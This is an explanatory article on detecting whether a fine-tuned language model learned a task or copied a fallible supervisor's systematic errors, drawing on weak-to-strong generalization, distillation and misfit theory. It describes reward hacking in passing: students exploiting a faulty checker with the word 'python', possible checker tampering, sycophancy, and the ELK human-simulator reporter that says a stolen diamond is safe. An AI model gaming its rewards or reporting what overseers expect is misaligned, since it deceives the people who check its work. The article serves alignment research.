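# How to tell whether a model has learned a task or copied its supervisor's mistakes

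## Why a falling loss does not show what a model has learned

A large language model does most of its learning in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers then give this text predictor examples to imitate or scores to raise, so that it learns to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code. The source of those examples or scores is the *supervisor* (or *reference*), which may be a human annotator, a larger model, a model trained to predict human preferences, or a program that checks final answers. The model in training is the *student*, and the correct answers, which are usually unavailable during training, are the *ground truth*.

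Because every supervisor makes mistakes, a student model can learn either the intended task or to reproduce the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. The two results look the same on every question the supervisor gets right. Developers follow training mainly through the loss, which falls as the student's outputs get closer to the answers the supervisor supplied. The loss falls in both cases, and it often falls further when the student learns to reproduce the mistakes.

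### Where a fallible supervisor enters

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of post-training, gives the student model a prompt and a finished answer, then adjusts its parameters to make that answer more probable. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this step used about 10,000 examples, mostly human-written, in the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. If the writer of an example misremembers a date, the wrong date becomes the target, and the loss falls when the student repeats it.

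In distillation, another model, called the teacher, replaces the human writer. The student model learns from text the teacher wrote or from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. Lambert reports that distillation has largely displaced human writing for instruction data, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale. But *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls the teacher an imperfect proxy for the distribution that developers want.

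Reinforcement learning trains the student on scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response the annotator will choose. The reward model then scores the student's own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. These scores contain two kinds of error, since annotators sometimes prefer an answer for bad reasons and the reward model predicts their choices imperfectly.

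For mathematics and code, a checking program can replace the reward model, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checkers and identifies four sources of error: the answer key may be wrong, the software that extracts the final answer may misread it, the checker may judge wrongly, and the student may gain enough access to tamper with the checker. In the studies it covers, rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject roughly 7 to 14% of right ones. A language model judging answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted as right). In code, a deliberate attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that still passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

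Current recipes chain these steps together. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi first documented for its model MiMo-V2-Flash, a developer trains a separate specialist for each domain and then distils them all into one student. Lambert counts nine such teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a coding specialist learns a mistake from a leaky test suite, distillation can therefore pass that mistake to the final model, even though the distillation step uses no test suite.

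### Errors a student can learn

Whether a supervisor's mistakes can pass to the student depends more on their structure than on their frequency. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in checkers, and the distinction also applies to other supervisors. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on the verdict a perfect checker would give, and on nothing else about the question or the response. It is *systematic* if it follows some property of the question or the response. For example, an annotator whose finger slips on one question in twenty makes random errors, while one who accepts any claim that carries a citation makes systematic errors.

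A student cannot predict when an annotator will mislabel an answer by accident, so the most it can do is lower its confidence slightly on every question. But it can learn the citation rule, and will then apply it to questions the annotator never saw. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable model labels data for a more capable student. They call the supervisor's errors "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

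Some systematic errors are also very easy to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. If annotators reward agreement, a model can lower its loss a good deal by learning one simple rule, and training is likely to find that rule. Simplicity can also favor the intended task. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, and a pretrained student may already represent the intended concept so well that this concept is the simplest function that nearly fits the labels. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students usually outperformed their supervisors, though they kept part of the supervisors' error. How much a given student copies has to be tested, and the loss is a poor test of it.

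### One thousand questions

Most of this training minimises *cross-entropy*. If the student gives probability p to the supervisor's label, the loss on that question is −ln p, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is 1%. The reported loss is the average over all questions.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 right. On 150 it errs by a pattern: it reverses the answer, say, whenever the question contains a double negative. On the remaining 50 it errs at random. Take first a student that always favours the true answer, with the same confidence c each time. It agrees with 800 labels and disagrees with 200, so its average loss is

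L(c) = −0.8 ln c − 0.2 ln(1 − c).

The loss is lowest, at 0.50 nats, when the student's confidence c is 0.8, and it rises to 0.93 when c is 0.99. The student therefore cannot get below 0.50 even though it answers every question correctly.

A second student has learned both the task and the supervisor's error pattern on double negatives. It agrees with 950 labels and disagrees only on the 50 random slips. At 95% confidence, its loss is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or 0.20 nats. This is less than half the first student's loss, because the second student copies the supervisor's 150 double-negative errors. Against the ground truth, it is right on 850 questions, the 800 that the supervisor got right and the 50 on which the supervisor slipped.

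The comparison is a little unfair to the first student, which might lower its confidence on double negatives alone. If its confidence is barely above 50% there and 94% elsewhere, its loss falls to about 0.29. The gap is then smaller, but the copying student still has a lower loss, 0.19, when it can also set its confidence on double negatives separately.

A loss of 0.20 does not show that a student has copied its supervisor's mistakes. A better supervisor might be right on 950 questions and wrong at random on the other 50. A student that learned only the truth from these labels would agree with 95% of them and also reach a loss of 0.20 nats. Its loss and agreement rate would match the earlier student's, but its accuracy would be 100% rather than 85%. Only someone who already knew how the supervisor errs could tell the two cases apart.

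The reason lies in what cross-entropy measures. Write q for the supervisor's distribution over answers and p for the student's. As Lambert sets out, the loss splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q‖p), where D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p).

The term H(q) is the supervisor's unpredictability, about 0.19 nats in the example, and no student can remove it. D(q‖p) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the supervisor's. It is 0.31 nats for the truthful student at 80% confidence and about 0.01 for the copying student. Minimising the loss means minimising this divergence, and the formula does not include the ground truth. The divergence that remains after training is the student's *misfit*. In this example, the truthful student is better but has a much larger misfit.

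KL divergence is not symmetric, and its direction affects how quickly an error spreads. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to close an eight-item list after the seventh item in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made. They then had each teacher grade text that the student wrote. With the forward divergence D(q‖p), the students' rate of the mistake rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. With the reverse divergence D(p‖q), it rose by less than 0.05 points, because the reverse form scales each update by the student's own probability of the token and so barely reinforces a mistake the student almost never makes. The reverse form seems to delay the mistake rather than prevent it, since three of eight runs with one pair of models picked it up over 210 steps.

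### Accuracy gained and errors copied

Burns and colleagues summarise a student's success with *performance gap recovered* (PGR), a measure still in use in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of transfer between models:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Each term is a score against the ground truth, and the ceiling is the same student's score after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's score. If the ceiling in the example is 100%, the copying student has a PGR of (85 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 0.25.

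A student can have a positive PGR and still copy many of its supervisor's errors. A *copied error* is a wrong answer that matches the supervisor's wrong answer and would not have occurred without that supervisor. The *copying rate* is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers that the student repeats, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. Another student might also score 85% but make its 150 errors on questions that the supervisor answered correctly. It would have the same PGR of 0.25 but a copying rate of zero. The first student needs better labels, while the second needs more capability or more training.

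### Why held-out labels do not help

The standard guard against a misleading training loss is to test the student on a held-out set, which contains labelled examples it never trains on. This catches *overfitting*, where a model fits its training examples and fails on new ones, but it misses copying if the same supervisor labelled the held-out set. On 1,000 new questions, the supervisor again reverses the double negatives, and so does the copying student. The table adds a third student, which has memorised every training label and guesses on anything new.

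| Student | Loss on training labels | Loss on new labels from the same supervisor | New questions right against ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the truth, 80% confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Copies the pattern, 95% confidence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Memorises the training labels | 0.00 | 0.69 | 50% |

The held-out column shows which student memorised, but the copying student scores best in it. Tiapkin and colleagues similarly distinguish overfitting from what they call teacher hacking, in which a student keeps getting closer to its teacher, even on validation data, while moving away from the ground truth.

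More data of the same kind does not help either. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, work this out exactly for linear regression with d predictors and n examples. A student trained on real outcomes with noise variance σ² has an expected excess error of σ²d/(n − d − 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A student trained on a teacher's outputs has an expected excess error of

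B + τ²d/(n − d − 1),

where τ² is the teacher's noise and B the size of its systematic error. The second term shrinks and B stays. A teacher with little noise can still be the better source when data are scarce. With d = 10, σ² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and B = 0.05, teacher labels win below 161 examples. At 10,000 examples the student trained on outcomes has an error of about 0.001, and the teacher's student is stuck near 0.05.

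Their test on real data came out the same way. The task was to predict which of 231,521 credit card complaints to a US consumer agency ended in monetary relief. The student trained on a teacher's probabilities ended up with the same decision cost as the teacher, while the student trained on actual outcomes ended up with a decision cost 8% lower.

In reinforcement learning, the reward curve can mislead in the same way as a loss curve. Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add decimal numbers, using checkers whose faults they controlled, and tracked both the reward the faulty checker gave and the reward a perfect checker would have given. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy plateaued well below the level reached with a sound checker. When the accepted word was "python", the models learned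 to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, which the faulty checker kept rewarding, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. How often a checker erred at the start of training did not predict how much it harmed accuracy.

### Reporting what is there or what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is an older statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault by choosing sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Some action sequences end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that false picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues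 therefore want to add a second output, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and to train it on cases simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers match whenever the person is right. When tampering succeeds, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

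If the humans label even one training case wrongly, as in the double-negative example, the human simulator has the lower loss because it repeats the mistake. Even with perfect labels, the loss would not distinguish the two reporters, because they would give the same answers throughout training. Which one training produces would then depend on the kind of function the training procedure favours.

Christiano and colleagues regard labelling mistakes as the easier half of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, training a second model to point out how a human judgment might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the result. However, the error rates they have in mind are very low. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, they can tolerate a rate well below one in 10,000, and for a billion examples they consider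 one in a billion. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and wrong labels for about 20% of PRM800K, a collection of ratings for steps in mathematical reasoning. Not all of those errors are systematic, but these rates are several orders of magnitude higher than the ones Christiano and colleagues consider.

The vault is a worst-case argument. It shows that a training method allows a human simulator, but not how often real training produces one. The risk may grow because, as Burns and colleagues note, future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour ready to use, whereas a strong model today may have no features suited to imitating a small model's errors. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of outside proposals, describes looking for a simulator by testing whether a reporter's internal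 activations help another model predict what humans will do.

A test of that kind usually gives each case a score, and *AUROC* is the common summary of how well the scores work. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a copied error, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. With 150 copied errors and 850 other answers, there are 127,500 ways to pair a copied error with another answer, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks 114,750 of those pairs correctly.

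Developers need evidence beyond agreement with the supervisor to tell learning from copying. This evidence comes from theory about what a student's misfit reveals, experiments that hide an answer key from training, and *probe sets*, which are questions kept out of training and answered by an independent source. Where correct answers are scarce, developers can also compare several references, train *activation probes* (small classifiers that read a property such as correctness from a model's internal activations), or run *anomaly detectors*, which score how far an example departs from a trusted set of normal ones.

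## What theory says can be known without correct answers

A developer who has no correct answers can still measure the student's misfit, the distance between its answers and the supervisor's at the end of training. Misfit may include both supervisor errors that the student did not copy and correct answers that it failed to learn. Theorists have worked out when misfit alone is enough to separate the two. Their results are cleanest for tasks with numerical answers, such as scoring an essay, where the loss is the squared difference between two numbers.

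Write f for the true answers, g for the supervisor's and s for the trained student's. The supervisor's error is ‖g − f‖², the squared difference between g and f averaged over all inputs. The student's error is ‖s − f‖², and the misfit is ‖g − s‖². The student's *gain* is the supervisor's error minus its own. If ⟨a, b⟩ stands for the average product of two quantities over all inputs, expanding the squares gives

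gain = 2⟨g − f, g − s⟩ − ‖g − s‖².

The last term, the misfit, can be computed without correct answers. The term before it compares the supervisor's errors, g − f, with the student's departures from the supervisor, g − s, so computing it requires the correct answers. The student gains accuracy when it departs from the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong and moves in the right direction, and it loses accuracy when it departs anywhere else.

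Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, use the same identity (with every term halved) to relate imitation to true performance:

‖s − f‖² − ‖g − s‖² = ‖g − f‖² − 2⟨g − f, g − s⟩.

The left side is the gap between the student's true error and its imitation error. If the student imitates perfectly, then s = g, the last term vanishes, and the gap equals the supervisor's error. A misfit of zero therefore means that the student has copied all of the supervisor's mistakes. A misfit that stays above zero is harder to interpret.

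### When misfit measures correction

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the gain (the supervisor's average squared error minus the student's) is at least as large as the misfit (the average squared difference between their scores). Suppose two essays both deserve a 2, and the student has to give them the same score because its internal features are identical for both. The supervisor scores them 5 and 1. The student's best fit is 3 for each, so the misfit is 4. The supervisor's average squared error is 5 and the student's is 1, so the gain is also 4. The supervisor scored one essay three points too high and the other one point too low, and the student copied the average of those errors by scoring both one point too high.

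The proof is a piece of geometry. Treat each possible set of answers as a point in space. Training picks s, the point closest to g among all those the student can reach. Suppose the truth f is also within reach, along with every point on the straight line from s to f. Moving a small fraction t of the way along that line changes the squared distance to g by

−2t⟨g − s, f − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖².

This change cannot be negative, since s was already the closest point. For very small t the second term is negligible, so ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ must be zero or less. In other words, the angle at s between the direction of the supervisor and the direction of the truth is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from g to f is then at least the sum of the other two:

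‖g − f‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖².

Moving the student's error to the left side gives the result, gain ≥ misfit.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, which may err in any pattern. Its assumptions concern the student and the task:

- The loss is squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a *convex* set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds when a developer freezes a model's internal features and trains only a final linear layer.
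- The set contains the true answers.
- Training finds the exact best fit over all inputs.

Under these conditions, the training loss stops falling when it reaches the misfit. This plateau is a good sign, because its value is a lower bound on how much of the supervisor's error the student has removed.

The condition about an exact best fit rules out regularisation, the common practice of penalising large parameters. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the true answer is always 1, the supervisor is perfect, and the student's regularisation halves whatever it fits. The student answers ½, so its misfit is ¼ and it is worse than its supervisor by the same ¼. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a similar result for ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty. If the supervisor's penalty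 was at or above its best value, a student trained on the supervisor's labels by ridge regression cannot beat the supervisor.

Charikar and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the best available student is still a squared distance ε from the truth, and training uses n examples, the bound loosens by terms that grow like √ε and terms that shrink like n^(−1/4). Halving the n^(−1/4) terms takes sixteen times as many examples.

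In their simulations, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly, as the geometry predicts for a final linear layer and a representable target, where the angle is exactly 90 degrees. The match also held on three datasets of molecular properties, and with a nonlinear function applied to the linear layer's output, which makes the set of students non-convex.

Charikar and colleagues then swapped the two models, so that the one with better features supervised the one with worse features. Misfit now measured how much accuracy the student had lost instead of how much it had gained. The same reversal appeared without a swap when they pretrained both networks on far less data, because the eight-layer student then learned worse features than its two-layer supervisor. A developer can therefore read misfit as correction only if they already know that the student has the better representation.

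They also suggest choosing among students trained by different supervisors by taking the one with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. This picked the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.00 when another had 3.84. The rule requires the supervisor's true error, so it can't be used without any correct answers.

Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to that case, with KL divergence as the misfit. Their result requires training to minimise the reverse divergence D(p‖q), where p is the student's distribution, whereas ordinary fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence. It also requires a different model. The average of two logistic classifiers is not a logistic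 classifier, so they train a weighted mixture of k output layers, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments, the gain followed the misfit closely with k around 100.

### Two worlds with the same data

The hardest condition to check is that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai show what happens when the student cannot, using an example small enough to work by hand.

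Each input consists of three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, so the student's closest fit is 2u + z, which leaves a residual of v and a misfit of 1. The true answer is u/2 + v in one possible world (the plus world) and −u/2 − v in another (the minus world).

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
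| True answer | u/2 + v | −u/2 − v |
| Supervisor 1's answer | 2u + z + v | 2u + z + v |
| Student's answer | 2u + z | 2u + z |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

Losing the supervisor's v term made the student do worse in the plus world, where the term was correct, and better in the minus world, where it had the wrong sign.

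Without correct answers, a developer can collect only the inputs, the supervisor's labels, the trained student and its loss, and these are the same in both worlds. Any rule that uses only this material therefore gives the same answer in both worlds about whether the student beats its supervisor, and that answer is wrong in one of them. A rule that tosses a coin is wrong half the time. Collecting more unlabelled data or training more students does not help.

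Adding a second supervisor, which answers −2u + z − v, does not help either. Its gain is 3 in the plus world and −1 in the minus world, and disagreements between supervisors do not reveal an error they share. The student is able to learn the task, since training on correct answers would give it an error of 1 in both worlds, well below that of either supervisor.

Another way of writing the gain isolates the missing piece:

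gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩.

The first two terms are the average squares of the supervisor's and the student's answers, here 6 and 5, and a developer can compute both. The last term depends on the truth only through the truth's average product with the residual g − s. That average is +1 in the plus world, which makes the gain 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, and −1 in the minus world, which makes the gain 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

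This also explains why Charikar and colleagues didn't need correct answers. When a linear student fits its supervisor's answers as closely as it can, the residual is uncorrelated with anything the student can represent. If the student can represent the correct answers, the missing number is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

In a middle case, we know an upper limit ρ on the size (root mean square) of the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. If m is the square root of the misfit, the gain must lie between m² − 2ρm and m² + 2ρm, so it is certainly positive when m exceeds 2ρ. In the example, m and ρ are both 1, so the range runs from −1 to 3, and the gains in the two worlds are its endpoints. The limit has to come from outside knowledge, because unlabelled data cannot supply it.

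Even when the student can represent the target, misfit measures only the error that the student removed. If v is taken out of the truth, leaving u/2 in one world and −u/2 in the other, the gain is 1 in both, as the theorem predicts. But the student's error is 3.25 in one and 7.25 in the other, and all of it comes from the supervisor. The performance gap recovered would be about 24% in one world and 12% in the other, although the data a developer could see would be the same in both.

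Li and Cai are mainly concerned with how to choose a supervisor. A linear student that fits its supervisor as closely as it can copies all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and none of the rest. Equally accurate supervisors can differ in how much of their error the student copies. In two cases that Li and Cai construct, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same pattern.

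### What a few correct labels add

A developer can estimate the missing number from a sample of correct labels, because the number is an average. Li and Cai call such labels *anchors*. The developer multiplies each anchor by the residual g − s on the same input, then averages the products. In the two-world example, the product is 0.5 or 1.5 in the plus world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the minus world, so a single noise-free anchor would identify the world. Real tasks have many more than two candidate truths and some label noise, so they need more anchors.

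In their model, the number of anchors that gives the right sign for the gain, with a probability δ of failure, grows in proportion to

(σ²/γ²) ln(1/δ).

Here σ is the amount of noise and γ is the margin, the distance of the gain from zero. Classifying a student that is only slightly better or worse than its supervisor takes many anchors, since halving the margin quadruples the number needed. The formula does not include the size of the student's representation, so a larger student is not in itself harder to check.

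Checking many supervisors at once can require more anchors, depending on how their residuals are related. If all the supervisors leave the same residual, one estimate works for all of them, but if the residuals are independent, the number of anchors grows with the logarithm of the number of supervisors. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of getting at least one sign wrong, about 100 to 110 anchors were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors with identical residuals. With independent residuals, the number needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

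Deciding how much weight to give each supervisor requires different information about the truth. In the two-world example, the best mixture for the student is five eighths of supervisor 1 and three eighths of supervisor 2 in the plus world, and the reverse in the minus world. An equal mixture adds 0.25 to the error in either world, and no rule without anchors can guarantee a smaller increase. With n anchors, the expected extra error from choosing weights falls in proportion to d/n, where d is at most the number of supervisors minus one.

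These figures assume that randomly chosen anchors include the inputs that matter. If a mistake affects a fraction p of inputs, n random anchors miss it completely with probability (1 − p)^n. If it affects 1% of inputs, 110 anchors miss it about one time in three. The number of anchors needed in practice therefore depends heavily on how rare the errors of interest are.

### What the supervisor's answers leave out

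A supervisor can also be wrong because it cannot represent part of the task. Hara and Hino study this case in distillation, using small nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. In their model, the true rule depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent, and a single parameter sets its strength. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, so the factor never influences the student's updates.

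The imitation error provably follows exactly the same path during training, however strong the missing factor is. The student's true error rises with that strength, and it rises faster when the true rule has more hidden units. With twelve hidden units and a strength of 0.15, the true error exceeded the imitation error by about 0.27. The imitation errors ranged from roughly 0.09 to 0.34. A larger student imitated better, but the gap between its true error and its imitation error hardly changed.

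If the student imitates the teacher well but the gap is large, the repair to try is a better teacher. If it imitates poorly and the gap is small, the repair to try is a larger student. Computing the gap requires the true error, and when that is unavailable, Hara and Hino suggest outside evaluations of the teacher or comparison with other references. A gap of zero does not mean the teacher is correct. When they switch off the missing factor, their teacher still differs from the truth, but the gap is zero because the cross term in the identity exactly cancels the teacher's error.

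Their student also starts with no trace of the missing factor, whereas a pretrained student may already have it. Moniri and Hassani analyse a two-layer network that learns the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its teacher and keeps from pretraining a harder part that the teacher never learned. A student can therefore contain structure that is absent from the labels.

### From linear students to fine-tuned language models

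The projection argument requires the set of functions a model can reach to be convex. This condition fails when fine-tuning updates the model's internal features as well as its final layer, as it usually does, because a single network generally cannot produce the average of the outputs of two networks of the same design. A more basic problem is that a large model, given enough data, can learn to reproduce a weaker supervisor almost exactly. The closest point to the supervisor is then the supervisor itself, so training to the exact minimum would leave zero misfit and copy every systematic error. In practice, the remaining misfit depends largely on when training stopped, so a plateau in the loss no longer gives a lower bound on the gain.

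Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a non-convex model that comes closer to this situation. In it, pretraining sets the student's starting point. If that point is near enough to the truth, training on the supervisor's labels moves the student closer until progress stalls at a distance that depends on the supervisor's bias. In simulations, students with a poor starting point never beat the supervisor, while those with a good one overtook it quickly but drifted back towards its level after long training. A developer watching only the loss would have had no reason to stop before this drift began.

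Yao and colleagues then tested 154 pretraining checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with models of about one billion parameters as supervisors. The tasks were to predict which responses were marked as better in two preference datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Students built on the earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisors, but those built on later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off. This supports the role of pretraining, but they trained only a linear output layer on a frozen model, for a single pass through the data. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues saw substantially larger gains when they updated the features too, so the theory covers the weaker version of the effect.

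Some of the results do not depend on linearity. The identities for the gain follow from algebra and hold for any student under squared error. The two-world argument also holds, because changing the correct answers does not change any unlabelled observation, however the student was trained. The main result that does require linearity is Li and Cai's shortcut for combining supervisors. For a linear student, training on a mixture of supervisors' labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each supervisor, so a developer can evaluate every mixture from a few training runs. A fine-tuned model needs a new run for each mixture.

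Because of non-identification, a developer without correct answers can't be certain whether a model has learned the task or copied its supervisor's mistakes, but may still be able to make a good guess. When a student pretrained on a lot of mostly sensible text departs from its supervisor, it is more likely to move towards the truth than away from it, and the later Pythia and OLMo checkpoints fit that expectation. To find out how far to trust it for a given kind of task and supervisor, developers need to test it on tasks whose correct answers are already known.

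## Experiments in which the correct answers are hidden from training

Researchers can run these experiments on tasks whose correct answers they already have. They train the student only on a fallible supervisor's labels and grade it against the correct answers, so they can track its true accuracy alongside the loss. The main experiments of this kind have used a supervisor weaker than the student, a stronger but imperfect one, or one with a deliberately planted error.

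### OpenAI's weak-to-strong study

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what would happen when people had to supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on the correct answers to half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, and its performance was the ceiling in the PGR formula.

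All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the comparisons of responses that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task closest to real post-training, it was usually about 10%.

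Burns and colleagues also used the answer key to measure the student's true accuracy during training. Accuracy usually rose from start to finish when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but when the gap was large, it often rose and then fell well before the student had completed one epoch (a single pass through the data). The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual examples can't explain the fall. They concluded that the student was learning the supervisor's errors.

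On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy was highest gave a PGR 15 percentage points above the PGR at the end of training, and 10 points above the PGR from stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the same supervisor. The 10-point difference estimates how much PGR is lost by using the supervisor's own labels as the validation set. On reward modelling, stopping at the highest true accuracy improved PGR by about 5 points over the end of training. These gains may be slightly too large, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

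Burns and colleagues then counted how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student matches every correct answer, the two must also agree on at least 10% of questions where the supervisor is wrong, so the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes may be coincidences, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer and the student might have chosen it anyway.

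On test questions that the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit its mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

They also tried to reduce copying by changing the loss. Their *confidence loss* adds a term that rewards the student for standing by its own answer:

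loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer rounded to yes or no).

CE is cross-entropy, and α rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. When the student strongly favors a different answer from the label, the second term partly offsets the first term's push toward the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the trained student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its training labels.

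However, the confidence loss slightly hurt smaller students, and it reinforces the answers the student already favors, whether or not they are correct. It also rounds answers so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which requires the developer to know roughly what share of answers should be "yes".

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, then filters the training data accordingly. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained on the filtered data performed nearly as well as students trained on correct answers, and sometimes better.

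### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues suspected that their good results depended on the small models' errors being hard to imitate. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor.

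They then replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor.

The same dependence appeared when they fine-tuned whole models. They made several sets of labels with identical accuracy but different errors. One set had errors on random questions, another on the longest questions, and a third on the questions a well-trained large model was most sure of. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned to copy the errors on the longest questions much faster than those of a real small model. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often improved throughout training.

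In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with a wide margin of error. The student had avoided copying its supervisor's errors when they were hard to predict, but it copied them once the question included the supervisor's opinion. The confidence loss, which had worked well on ordinary errors, mostly failed to prevent this.

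### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the basic experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). Every model scored almost perfectly on four of the 25 language datasets. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

The evidence for the remedies was weaker. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This only weakly contradicts the earlier result, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at comparable model sizes. EleutherAI also tried training a fresh copy of the student on the same data relabeled by the trained student, and dropping the 10% of labels that disagreed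 most with a classifier trained on the student's activations. Neither method helped consistently.

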